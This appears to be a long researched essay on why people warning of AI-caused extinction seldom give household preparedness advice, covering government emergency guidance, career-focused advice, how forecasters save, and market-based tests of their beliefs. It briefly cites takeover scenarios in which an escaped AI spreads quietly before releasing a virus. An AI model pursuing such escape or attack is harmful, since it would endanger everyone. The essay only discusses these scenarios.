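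Mowshowitz responds to such plans by asking what happens if the date passes. Someone who borrows money due in 2033, expecting the world to end first, still needs a way to repay it. He would make an exception for a mortgage, and sees some value in long loans at fixed rates, which Todd's guide also suggests. But he thinks people need far more confidence to gamble their finances on a short timeline than to campaign about the danger. This is also a reply to a common taunt about forecasters who keep their pensions, since someone who gives extinction a 20% chance has good reason both to warn people and to save for retirement.

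### Official advice to households

Governments give much more detailed instructions than any of these writers, but rarely connect them with AI. The Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency's *In case of crisis or war* (2024), a 32-page brochure, went to every household in Sweden. It asks people to be able to manage on their own for at least a week, so that help can go first to those who need it most. Its list of supplies includes three litres of water per person per day, food that needs little cooking, a battery or wind-up radio, a month's supply of prescription medicines and enough cash for a week. It also explains how to use a toilet that won't flush.

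The brochure never mentions AI, although one page warns of fake images, videos and voice recordings, and another of cyberattacks that knock out important computer systems, both of which AI makes easier. The agency's successor, MCF, mentions AI in its online advice, *Psychological defence*, but only in a sentence about how it has made fake content easier to create.

The European Commission recommended in March 2025 that people be able to support themselves for 72 hours. According to The Irish Times' *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack* (2025), the Commission had in mind floods, fires, pandemics and military attacks.

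The UK government started its "Prepare" website in May 2024. The main page, *Get prepared for emergencies*, covers severe weather, accidents, deliberate attacks and infrastructure failure but doesn't mention AI. But Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for the site, told the Mail that AI was a "chronic risk" that would make cyberattacks more likely. In October 2026 the government replaced the site with a three-year campaign called "Be Ready". In the announcement, *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), the Cabinet Office tells people to be ready for three days of disruption and gives storms and wildfires as examples. It doesn't mention cyberattacks, although they were apparently part of the reason for the campaign. AGCC's *Britons told to stockpile food and water for emergencies*, a summary of a Financial Times report, describes plans to advise people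 on cyber incidents too, after an Iran-linked attack on a small British energy facility.

Officials have given organisations more specific help. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Preparing for highly disruptive cyber incidents* explains how an organisation can get its people, plans and processes ready to respond and recover, but little of it would be useful to a family.

By the autumn of 2026 the popular media had begun to make the connection that governments avoided. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* promised advice on how to prepare for such attacks within a year. In November, Fox News Radio's *AI Apocalypse Looming* (2026) covered both AI and weaknesses in the power grid, and its guest, the former Navy SEAL Joel Lambert, told listeners to "Get your house in order". EconoTimes's *Former Homeland Security Adviser Urges U.S. AI Cyber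 Preparedness* reported that Charles Marino, who had advised the US Department of Homeland Security, said several recent intrusions showed signs of help from AI. He said families should keep enough supplies for one or two weeks without services such as energy and water, the same period as in the forum checklist. Protective advice about AI is becoming less rare, but much of it comes from security and survival experts instead of the people who forecast doom.

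### How good the advice is

Critics can fairly call most of this advice generic. A family without running water needs the same stored water whether an AI system, a foreign government or a storm cut off the supply. Because the advice is generic, a forecaster could give it in one sentence by linking to the Swedish brochure. But a forecaster might also reasonably leave the subject to civil defence agencies, which weakens the charge of neglect a little.

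Those agencies do miss a few things that matter more if AI is the danger. The Swedish brochure doesn't list a respirator, and its advice on infectious disease is mostly to follow the authorities' recommendations. It presents a cloud service as a suitable place for backups, but Levin worries that a sudden attack could destroy files in the cloud. Britain's three days may also be too short for an attack that hits many systems at once, although nobody knows how long repairs would take.

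A second complaint is that the advice suits people with money. This is a fair criticism of Levin's trip to Italy and of Todd's guide, since few people can choose their citizenship or afford a refuge in the countryside. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) says that practical advice is often shallow, quickly out of date or "aimed at a tiny elite", such as people who could get a job at a leading AI company.

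Emergency supplies are more affordable. *Governments Are Telling Their Citizens to Get Ready for Disaster* (2026) recounts that a friend with several children asked Margaret Killjoy whether to go into credit card debt to stockpile food. Killjoy said no and suggested spending an extra $5 to $10 on each shopping trip, which adds up to $260 to $520 a year at one trip a week. The Cabinet Office designed its campaign with charities and campaigners that work with groups such as food bank users. Some of the steps it recommends are free, including joining a register that tells utility companies who will need extra help. The Cabinet Office also argues that households that can look after themselves free the emergency services to help those that can't, so preparation also benefits others.

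Space can be as much of a problem as money. At three litres per person per day, a family of four needs 36 litres of drinking water for three days but 168 litres for two weeks, which would be awkward to store in a small flat.

The objection that nobody has tested any of this advice in an AI disaster is harder to answer. Some of the advice will certainly turn out wrong, as LessWrong's enthusiasm for copper tape did in 2020. Mowshowitz's suggestion to learn to code has also aged badly. Greenberg reports that by April 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson was saying that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code.

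The basic supplies have a better record, because people have needed water, light and medicine in long power cuts whatever the cause. Buying a torch that is never needed wastes only a few pounds, but someone who puts off having children because of a mistaken forecast may not be able to have them later.

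## The view that the warnings were written for specialists

Most people who advise households on emergencies study storms, power cuts or wars. People who forecast AI doom wrote for years mainly for researchers, donors and a few officials. These readers wanted to know how to lower the risk and often had skills to offer, so the standard advice to an individual was to change career. When Coxon's post spread in September 2026, a much larger audience went looking for advice and found what forecasters had written for those earlier readers. On this view, nobody deliberately left out household preparations such as storing water.

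### Karnofsky's missing call to action

In September 2021 Holden Karnofsky finished a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He estimated a better than 10% chance that AI would transform the world by 2036 and about a 50% chance that it would by 2060. In the final essay, *Call to Vigilance*, he wrote that people who spot a possible billion-dollar company get excited and rush at it, but his own reaction to the most important century was to sit down and feel slightly sick. He noted that writers who draw attention to a neglected problem usually end with something tangible for readers to do. He left this out because too many questions remained about which actions would help and which would do harm.

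Karnofsky's companion essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), explains the difficulty by contrasting two frames. In the "competition" frame, the main danger is that people with bad values get powerful AI first. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that everyone builds AI too quickly and loses control of it. Helping a well-meaning company move faster looks useful in the first frame but dangerous in the second. The right balance depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knew. Karnofsky had practical experience of this problem as co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* lists whether he regretted the grant among its topics.

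Karnofsky therefore asked readers to be vigilant, which meant doing the few things that seemed clearly good and getting into a position to do more later. They could learn about AI and policy, move towards a relevant career, and meet other people with the same concerns. They could also fill in a form to let him know they were available, because he often needed a particular kind of person, perhaps for a job at an organisation he funded. In 2024 he added a note sending readers to a similar census run by 80,000 Hours.

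The form is good evidence for the sociological explanation, since it shows a funder addressing possible recruits. A reader who only wanted to know whether to buy a respirator had no reason to fill it in. Karnofsky's uncertainty justifies caution about advice on how to contribute, since a grant to the wrong company might speed up a race. It has little bearing on advice about self-protection, because buying a respirator carries no such risk.

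### Careers as the standard answer

80,000 Hours had been giving career advice for about 15 years when Todd, one of its founders, published a book of the same name in 2026. In an interview for its podcast that year, he recalled that the organisation first urged readers to work on AI in about 2015 or 2016, around the time OpenAI was founded and the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Many of those who followed the advice now hold senior posts in nonprofits, safety teams and governments. Todd continued building the effective altruism movement instead, and almost wishes he had taken the advice himself.

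Some of 80,000 Hours' other advice from that period is now outdated. Its *How to get good at something useful* says the organization told many people to learn to code, which worked well for years but is now a much more doubtful suggestion.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to helping the arrival of AGI go well, but it remained a careers organisation. Its primer *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* tells people with some work experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. It tells those who can't change career to donate, spread clear thinking about the issue, or prepare to switch later. The primer notes that only a few thousand people work full time on the risks, which helps explain why recruitment came first.

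80,000 Hours does help readers with their private interests when these fall within its field. *How not to lose your job to AI* recommends avoiding long training periods and routine office jobs, favouring small or growing employers, saving more money and investing in one's mental health. Such life-planning advice is easy for the organisation's staff to give because they already study jobs and wages, but they have no similar expertise in emergency supplies.

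Todd's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked him about listeners who want to do good but won't take an AI job. He began by widening the idea of an AI job. Organisations working on the risks need managers, accountants, lawyers and writers, and people can often move into such roles within months. He then suggested three things for those who stay where they are:

- They can donate. METR, the evaluator, had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two of them in the next quarter.
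- They can help others understand what is happening, even by correcting misconceptions on social media.
- They can build political support for a pause, which Todd thinks would be very useful even if it lasted only a year or two.

He also discussed how a person should choose which timeline to plan for. If AGI is close, few people are working on the problem, so each one counts for more. But someone who spends ten years rising through government might become 10 or 100 times more useful than a new graduate. Todd thinks the best year to aim for is when the person's growing ability balances the shrinking value of each contribution. If impact is the product of the two, it peaks when ability is growing at the same percentage rate as the value of a contribution is falling. A graduate whose ability grows by 40% a year while that value falls by 20% should keep training, since their impact grows by 12%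 a year (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12). This is careful advice about how to help most, but it doesn't address the graduate's own safety.

When the conversation turned to private interests, Todd said that young people should look for skills that are hard to automate, become more useful alongside AI, take others a long time to learn, and produce something society would buy much more of. But he doubted that anyone needs to find work that will still be safe in 40 years. If AI has caused an existential catastrophe by then, the job won't matter, and if it hasn't, society will probably be 100 or 1,000 times richer. "Don't worry, you'll be dead," Qureshi joked. This was close to the "death or abundance" reasoning Todd had objected to in his earlier interview, although he applied it only to the distant future. Qureshi pointed out that the richer future assumes somebody has dealt with inequality. Todd replied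 that inequality would have to rise enormously, with no redistribution at all, to leave ordinary people worse off than today.

In a 2024 LessWrong post, *robo's Shortform*, robo complained that specialists had answered the question of how to stop people building dangerous AI with "research how to build AIs", and that asking governments to ban it seemed "gauche". robo expected a moment when 40% of the public would realise that AI could take over, and found almost no posts about what to do with that support. robo describes the post as a gut feeling, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that specialists had neglected ordinary politics as well as household supplies, as one would expect if they were mostly talking to each other.

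### Other reasons for holding back

Forecasters might also have professional reasons to say little. Karnofsky's uncertainty is the best documented, but the 80,000 Hours primer goes further, calling it "extremely hard" to know whether one's work makes things better or worse and adding that anyone who feels confident probably isn't thinking carefully enough. The primer still recommends hundreds of jobs, so uncertainty evidently didn't stop its author from giving advice on a question the author wanted to answer.

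A second reason is the fear of rash acts. Karnofsky, worried about token gestures, told readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on. The AI Futures Project's advice page asked readers to avoid extreme uncooperative actions. Neither warning is about panic. The clearest statement of that fear comes from the politician who opposed publishing details of *Protect and Survive* in 1980. Fear of causing panic would be an odd motive for people who publicly predict extinction, since a reader who has just learned that everyone may die by 2030 is unlikely to panic at a suggestion to buy basic emergency supplies.

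Those who write guides show little reluctance to give financial advice, though such reluctance would also be understandable, since a mistaken forecast could cost people their savings. 80,000 Hours tells readers to save more, and Todd, Levin and Mowshowitz all give advice about money. Reluctance may still affect forecasters who have written nothing on the subject, but their silence alone is not enough to show this.

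The explanation that forecasters wished to look sober to policymakers has better support. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, was told at the outset that lawmakers would never back a statement as strongly worded as its own. One in three of the lawmakers it met did, publicly acknowledging the risk of extinction and calling for targeted regulation. Those who agreed to a meeting were probably more sympathetic than the rest, but the prediction was clearly too pessimistic. Forecasters who softened their language because they expected the same resistance may also have misjudged their audience.

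Legislators may still be more receptive to warnings of extinction than to advice about storing food, because preppers have a poor reputation. In a comment on a list of proposed projects from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, one reader dismissed it all as "second coming/prepper level stuff". A think tank that wants officials to take it seriously has some reason to avoid that comparison.

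### What general readers asked for

Another reader of the same list asked, "What can regular, private individuals do to prepare, if anything?" It is a fair question for people who work on preparation professionally, but a list of projects for researchers and funders could easily leave it unanswered.

*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously*, an anonymous essay by someone trying to plan a career, complains more specifically that serious forecasters "hedge so carefully they leave you with nothing to act on". Its survey of forecasts shows the problem. A large poll of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Two leading modellers expected transformative AI between 2029 and 2034, while prediction markets clustered around 2031. These groups weren't all forecasting the same thing, and someone choosing a degree would want to know which date to believe.

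Uncertainty about dates is a poor excuse for offering no advice, even if it is why forecasters hedge. The essay hedges too, and its "bottom line" calls it "plausible" that AI will work with little supervision in parts of the economy within a decade. So it recommends only steps that would be worth taking even if nothing transformative happened for fifteen years. It advises workers to concentrate on problems whose answers are hard to check, and people early in their careers to try a task themselves before comparing their work with an AI system's. It advises everyone to use hardware security keys, keep up their savings, and confirm important requests through a second channel.

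Such questions became more common after Coxon's post. Forlini said "the most essential question" was what to do about the danger. On 20 September, Oliver (2026) wrote in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?* that he was no expert and had little choice but to believe the serious people who were. He had read countless articles repeating the same facts about the Hugging Face attack, and wanted to know how people should live with the warnings and what they could do or say.

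### Guidance after September 2026

If forecasters gave little public advice because the public wasn't listening, they should have given more once people started listening. They did to some extent, but the change began earlier. The Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide* (2026), which lists five questions about AI to ask midterm candidates, was online by July. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* asks people to urge their representative to back a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their models. It was online by 9 September, so 5 Calls may have written it before Coxon resigned.

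Clearer signs of a wider audience followed. On 10 September, Craven (2026) included "the AI-apocalypse" in *Chop Wood, Carry Water 9/10*, a newsletter of daily political actions that also covered election protection and a candidate's campaign in Maine. Her readers hadn't subscribed to learn about AI. The specialists were slower to change. 80,000 Hours updated its main AI page on 17 September, nine days after Coxon's post, but still titled it *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*.

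By late November, 80,000 Hours was addressing people who would never take such a job. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, promises seven projects that "millions can help with". He argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet treat it as a top priority, and that politicians would act if they did. He therefore begins by suggesting that readers tell friends, family and colleagues about their concerns, speak up on social media, and contact elected representatives. He tells readers to pick one project and "start this week", whereas Karnofsky had told people five years earlier not to rush.

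Another November appeal, *We’re Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026), sought that many calls to state legislators by May 2027 in support of recommendations that included a cap on AI self-improvement. The figure comes from a model of how many messages it takes to pass a law, and it is far more precise than any such model can justify. It amounts to about one call for every 1,700 Californians. If the calls got the law passed, the law would need to lower the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 42,000 for the average call to have the one-in-a-billion effect assumed in the earlier example.

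The shift was incomplete. On 25 November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups had received far less money than the rest of the field. Gates had founded one such group and was appealing for funds on behalf of others, and so had an interest in making this claim. A week later, *Simple habbits to reduce AI risk* (Kendiukhov, 2026) suggested habits for people already working on AI safety. The first was to keep AI agents running until they had used up one's paid allowance, and the third was to email representatives.

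All this advice asks the public to help prevent a disaster. The timing fits the sociological explanation, but the midterm elections and that summer's incidents may have caused some of the growth, and people were also writing more about AI of every kind.

This explanation accounts less well for the lack of protective advice. Wiblin was willing to give such advice in 2020, when he and two colleagues recorded an episode on COVID-19 that covered what individuals could do. In November 2026 he again had a general audience, and he knew that many of his readers felt powerless, but he chose to write about "the most useful ways to help". A specialist audience can explain why the public once received career advice, but not easily why a writer who had stopped addressing specialists still didn't set out to tell people how to protect themselves. Lack of time is also a weak explanation, since LessWrong's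 members compiled household tips on COVID-19 in about two weeks, and Wiblin's list appeared eleven weeks after Coxon's post.

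## The view that the silence counts against the warnings

Sceptics explain the missing advice less charitably. Some say that talk of doom is promotion, because it makes AI sound powerful and draws attention away from the harm AI already does. This argument is weak against forecasters who want to ban the technology. Others say that people who truly expected a catastrophe within ten years would live differently and tell everyone else to do the same. Several of the best-known forecasters have changed how they live, but they have rarely advised anyone to follow their example.

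### Doom talk as promotion

Six days after Coxon's post, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asked why three very rich executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX, had joined the calls for a slowdown. She raised the possibility that it was hype to attract investment, and pointed out that the people who profit from AI will probably profit from spending on AI safety too. But she argued that, whatever their motives, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

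The writer Cory Doctorow had made a similar complaint that April. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), he called worrying about what to do if AI becomes intelligent "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". In the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* (October 2025), Vince Lynch, who runs an AI company in California, explained how the marketing might work. He said people will want to give money to whichever company is building "the smartest thing that's ever existed". Lynch was talking about claims that AGI is close, not claims that it will kill people, but claims that AI could kill everyone also imply that it would be very capable.

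Ball makes a subtler case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, November 2026). He thinks technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of exceptionally clever men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". He was dismayed that journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities simply because they had helped to build the technology. He objects to the framing of the debate, so a lower probability of extinction would not satisfy him.

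Promotion would explain the missing household advice fairly well if the warnings came only from AI companies. A company may gain when investors think its product is immensely powerful, but it gains nothing by telling customers to store water. Promotion is a weaker explanation for MIRI, which has no AI to sell and wants an international ban, yet also leaves household advice out of its guide. MIRI does ask for donations, and its leaders have a book to sell, but a group promoting the industry would be unlikely to ask for a ban. Lennard also concedes that AI shares fell in the days around the September warnings. This is some evidence against the promotion explanation, though a few days of share prices can't show whether doom talk attracts investors in the long run.

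Her complaint about distraction could be right even if every forecaster is sincere. But she also reports that opposition to data centres was growing while the warnings spread. Lichtenberg thought this backlash helped Coxon's post reach so many people, so the two worries may strengthen each other.

### How forecasters live

Nate Soares, who left Google for MIRI in 2014, no longer saves for retirement. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he still has the workplace retirement account he opened at Google but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. When a podcast host asked whether humans would probably be gone within a decade, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point".

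Soares's choice not to save has already cost him money, because ten years have passed without a catastrophe. He doesn't seem to have spent those years on pleasure. In 1948 C. S. Lewis wrote that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people doing sensible, human things such as playing tennis. Soares would rather it "find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties". He said he does everything he can to prevent extinction and doesn't think it inevitable.

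The journalist Rob Price reported more cases in *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker* (Business Insider, August 2025). The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 reprinted the article in translation in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo told Price that he stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28. He has a lot of money, mostly from shares, and plans to have less every year. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on a podcast that he had stopped too, because he couldn't imagine his money sitting in an account until he was 60 while the world changed so much. Bricken's reason would hold even if the change were wonderful, so his decision is weak evidence that he expects to die.

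A researcher whom Price calls Henry comes closest to the sceptics' idea of how a believer should behave. He works at a small safety laboratory near San Francisco, and thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten humanity's existence within a few years. He has given up dating to concentrate on his work, and donates a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. He also planned a shelter against engineered disease, which works as follows:

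- A fan blows air into a sealed tent of the kind people use for growing plants.
- The air first passes through several high-grade filters, which remove germs.
- The pressure inside stays slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through any gaps instead of in.

He estimated the cost at under $10,000, including three years of food, and later turned to buying land in California for something more permanent. Ulrik Horn, an entrepreneur in Stockholm, has taken advance orders for a ready-made version at $39,000. Horn worries that AI will speed up work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

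Henry asked for a false name because preppers have a bad reputation, and because he would look foolish if humanity turned out fine. Other forecasters may keep quiet about preparations they believe in for the same reasons. His shelter also shows that at least one person who considers the danger high thinks private measures can help, presumably because he expects some of the possible attacks to be survivable.

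Other people in Price's report respond to AI in the opposite way. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI start-up, sees the next few years as his last chance to build wealth for his children before AI makes human work much less valuable. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts the grand predictions but is saving more because of the uncertainty. A large pension is therefore poor evidence that someone disbelieves the forecasts. People who expect great change may save a lot, save nothing or, like Aella, a sex researcher and sex worker with a large online following, gradually spend their savings and hold wilder parties.

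### Executives and their refuges

The best-known refuges belong to executives, and their purpose is often unclear. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly began work on his Hawaiian estate in 2014, long before the present AI boom. According to the BBC, the plans include a shelter with its own energy and food, though he denies that it is a doomsday bunker and compares it to a basement. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has claimed that about half of the super-rich have some "apocalypse insurance", often a house in New Zealand, but such a house might be for war, disease or civil unrest rather than AI.

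In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". Fortune (2025) explains that he expected governments everywhere to want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection. He was thinking of human rivals, against whom a bunker might be of some use, rather than an AI hunting down survivors.

Altman described his supplies to the New Yorker in 2016. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) quotes the list, which includes guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to". The article presents it as preparation for an AI disaster, but the list also includes potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, so he evidently had other dangers in mind too. Without the guns, gold and land, his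 list is fairly close to what the Swedish government recommends to everyone.

These are all individual cases, and reporters choose people partly because they are unusual, so a researcher who fears AI but pays into a pension every month is less likely to be reported on. There seems to be no published survey of how people with short timelines save, or of whether they put off having children. Kokotajlo told Price that he knows many AI researchers who are spending their savings, but that is hearsay from a small circle. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong's readers, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The first two replies both argued for continuing to save. One commenter reasoned that a person with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%.

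### Cowen's challenge

Economists have proposed a test that looks at investments instead of interviews. Tyler Cowen asks why people who fear AI don't bet against the stock market. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he reports that many of them say nobody can profit from the apocalypse. He replies that prices should start falling as the signs get worse, and that a believer could send the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering for the few years left.

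Cowen made the challenge more specific in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). He says worried people should keep most of their money in ordinary investments but spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which give the holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price before a certain date. He recommends options whose fixed price is far below the asset's current price. These are cheap and pay out only after a severe fall. He thinks few worriers, if any, have bought them, and suspects that "deep down" they sense that AI won't be so bad.

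The blog Strange Loop Canon points out that someone who bets against the market in the usual way may run out of money before other investors come to agree. Cowen's version of the bet avoids this problem because a person who buys a put can lose only what it cost.

Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it will kill everyone. Chivers thinks betting against the market would be a mistake if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies. Cowen replied that most bad scenarios include a period of visible catastrophe, when the options would pay out and there would still be time to use the money.

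The value of the bet depends on the forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that puts return an average of 70 cents per dollar from ordinary crashes, because buyers pay extra for the insurance. To break even, a believer needs AI catastrophes to supply the other 30 cents. Suppose also that half of those catastrophes start with a market crash that leaves time to spend the winnings. At Hubinger's risk of about 1% a year, the puts would have to pay 60 times their price in such a crash to be worth buying. At 7% a year, or roughly a 50% chance within a decade, they would have to pay about nine times their price.

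The challenge is therefore much more awkward for Soares than for Hubinger. But Soares expects little warning. In his book with Yudkowsky, an escaped AI spreads quietly before releasing a virus, and he told the podcast that a real one would probably move faster. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the economy is booming when the attack comes, so puts bought every year would all expire worthless. Cowen's case is stronger against forecasters who expect survivable disasters. A cyberattack that shut down the power grid could cause stocks to fall sharply, and the people affected could use the payout.

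Yglesias (2026) gives a different reply in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. The investment advice he hears from people worried about AI safety is mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. He reasons that they believe AI will transform the economy and may then kill everyone, and that the first belief matters far more to an investor. Someone who disagreed with them would bet that AI is a bubble. He finds it "a little embarrassing" that their investments look so much like those of AI optimists.

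Cowen dismisses such investments as easy bets, because shares usually earn a normal return even when their owner's theory is wrong. That criticism is fair for ordinary shares, but less so for another bet Yglesias describes, options that pay out only if the whole market rises very fast. Buyers of these options lose everything they paid if AI merely does quite well, so buying them is good evidence that someone expects rapid change, though not that they expect extinction.

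People can bet directly on extinction only if the sceptic pays first. The economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 on those terms, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030. Over about 13 years, this amounts to a loan at 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, the bet is good for him only if he thinks the chance of extinction by 2030 is above about 35%.

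### What interest rates might reveal

If many people wanted loans like Yudkowsky's, interest rates would rise. *AGI and the EMH* (Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, 2023) uses this to test what investors expect. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in the future, or if they expect to be dead. If either belief became common, fewer people would lend and more would want to borrow, so the *real interest rate*, the rate after inflation, would rise until people were willing to save again.

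The standard theory behind the argument fits in one line:

$$r\approx\rho+h+\gamma g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, while $\rho$ and $h$ again stand for impatience and the yearly chance that money stops mattering. $g$ is expected growth in consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. The formula leaves out the saving people do as a precaution against an uncertain future, which lowers the rate. The table assumes $\gamma$ is 2 and shows roughly how far rates would rise if all investors shared a given belief.

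| Belief | Rise in the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction within a decade | 1 percentage point |
| 50% chance of extinction within a decade | 7 percentage points |
| Consumption growing at 10% a year instead of 2% | 16 percentage points |

In January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. An academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, appeared in November 2023.

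Rates have risen somewhat since then. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 2.4% in July 2026, the highest in more than two years, according to Costa (2026) in *Macro Update*. Investors don't share Soares's forecast, because if that yield included seven points for the risk of extinction, it would otherwise be almost 5% below zero. They might share Hubinger's, because one point is hard to detect among everything else that moves interest rates. Costa links the rise to war and government borrowing, while a Reuters columnist thinks bond markets may at last be adjusting to spending on AI, with oil prices also contributing. Kirchner suggests in *What's not to like about rising bond yields?* that Halperin might consider the increase too small for an AI that transforms economic growth.

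Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around 30 AI model releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks, although on the simplest reading of the theory, impressive models should push yields up. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

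In the economists' simplest model, an average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or a world so abundant that money is useless. It would be odd for investors to think both outcomes less likely whenever AI improves, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. The gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save a lot and buy safe bonds. AI might also improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but the economists conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution post about an earlier version of the study, answered its title question with "No".

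*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), a follow-up, extended the analysis to models that anyone can download. Yields typically rose by about 0.1 points around those releases, but the combined effect of all releases was hard to distinguish from zero. This evidence therefore does not show that investors became more or less worried about extinction.

The theory may also be wrong about saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly brings new goods, such as the extra years of life Todd mentions, people have a reason to save for them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents a model in which a household's share of the income from AI depends on how rich it is when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete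 to save more, as Choudery is doing, and interest rates still rise.

Even a perfect version of this test would reveal little about whether forecasters are sincere. The few thousand people who work full time on the risks from AI could all empty their pension accounts without noticeably moving the price of US government bonds. The test measures what investors as a whole expect, and it can't distinguish fear of extinction from hope of an economic boom, because both raise interest rates.

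### Sincerity and truth

Personal sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than a failure to buy supplies is of insincerity. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Ball notes that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Someone who was only advertising AI would have little reason to do either. The evidence is more mixed for people who warn of extinction but keep their jobs at AI companies, since they profit if the technology succeeds. Some may stay because, as Coxon reported, they don't trust anyone else to develop the technology first.

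If someone who warns of AI doom lives an ordinary life, that is only weak evidence that they are insincere. By the spending formula given earlier, someone with $200,000 who shares Hubinger's 10% estimate should spend only about $2,000 more a year, too little for others to notice. Someone who puts the chance at 50% or more should live in a visibly different way, as Soares, Kokotajlo and Henry do.

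The sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that believers would also tell others to change. Kokotajlo has stopped saving for retirement, but his organisation's page of advice to the public doesn't mention savings. He may have good reasons for leaving them out. He can afford to be wrong because he has money from his shares, whereas a nurse who stopped saving at 28 might be very poor in old age. Other insiders seem not to know what to recommend. Qureshi introduces an 80,000 Hours interview with a woman who had asked AI researchers what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea and didn't expect many jobs to be left.

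None of this bears much on whether the forecasts are true, since whether Soares pays into a pension doesn't affect how hard it is to align a superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus judges the forecaster and the forecast separately in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defends Coxon against personal attacks and values his account of what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think, but tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Thorstad suggested to Price how sincere and intelligent people might come to share a mistaken view. Many of those who fear AI live and work near one another in the San Francisco area and follow the same forums and podcasts, and he thinks that people immersed in an extreme view of AI often find it hard to give up.

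## How the public responds to warnings without a personal step

Even forecasters who are sincere and right can lose their audience, and most of the remedies they propose depend on voters demanding them. So it matters whether people who are told that AI may kill everyone, but not what to do at home, become concerned or stop paying attention. A well-known theory of fear predicts that many will stop paying attention. Experiments on health warnings support only a milder version of that theory. The few studies of AI warnings have found more agreement than denial, though they measured opinions, not actions.

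### Witte's model of fear

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Some fear appeals work, while others fail or seem to backfire. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). In her *extended parallel process model*, people make two judgements, one after the other.

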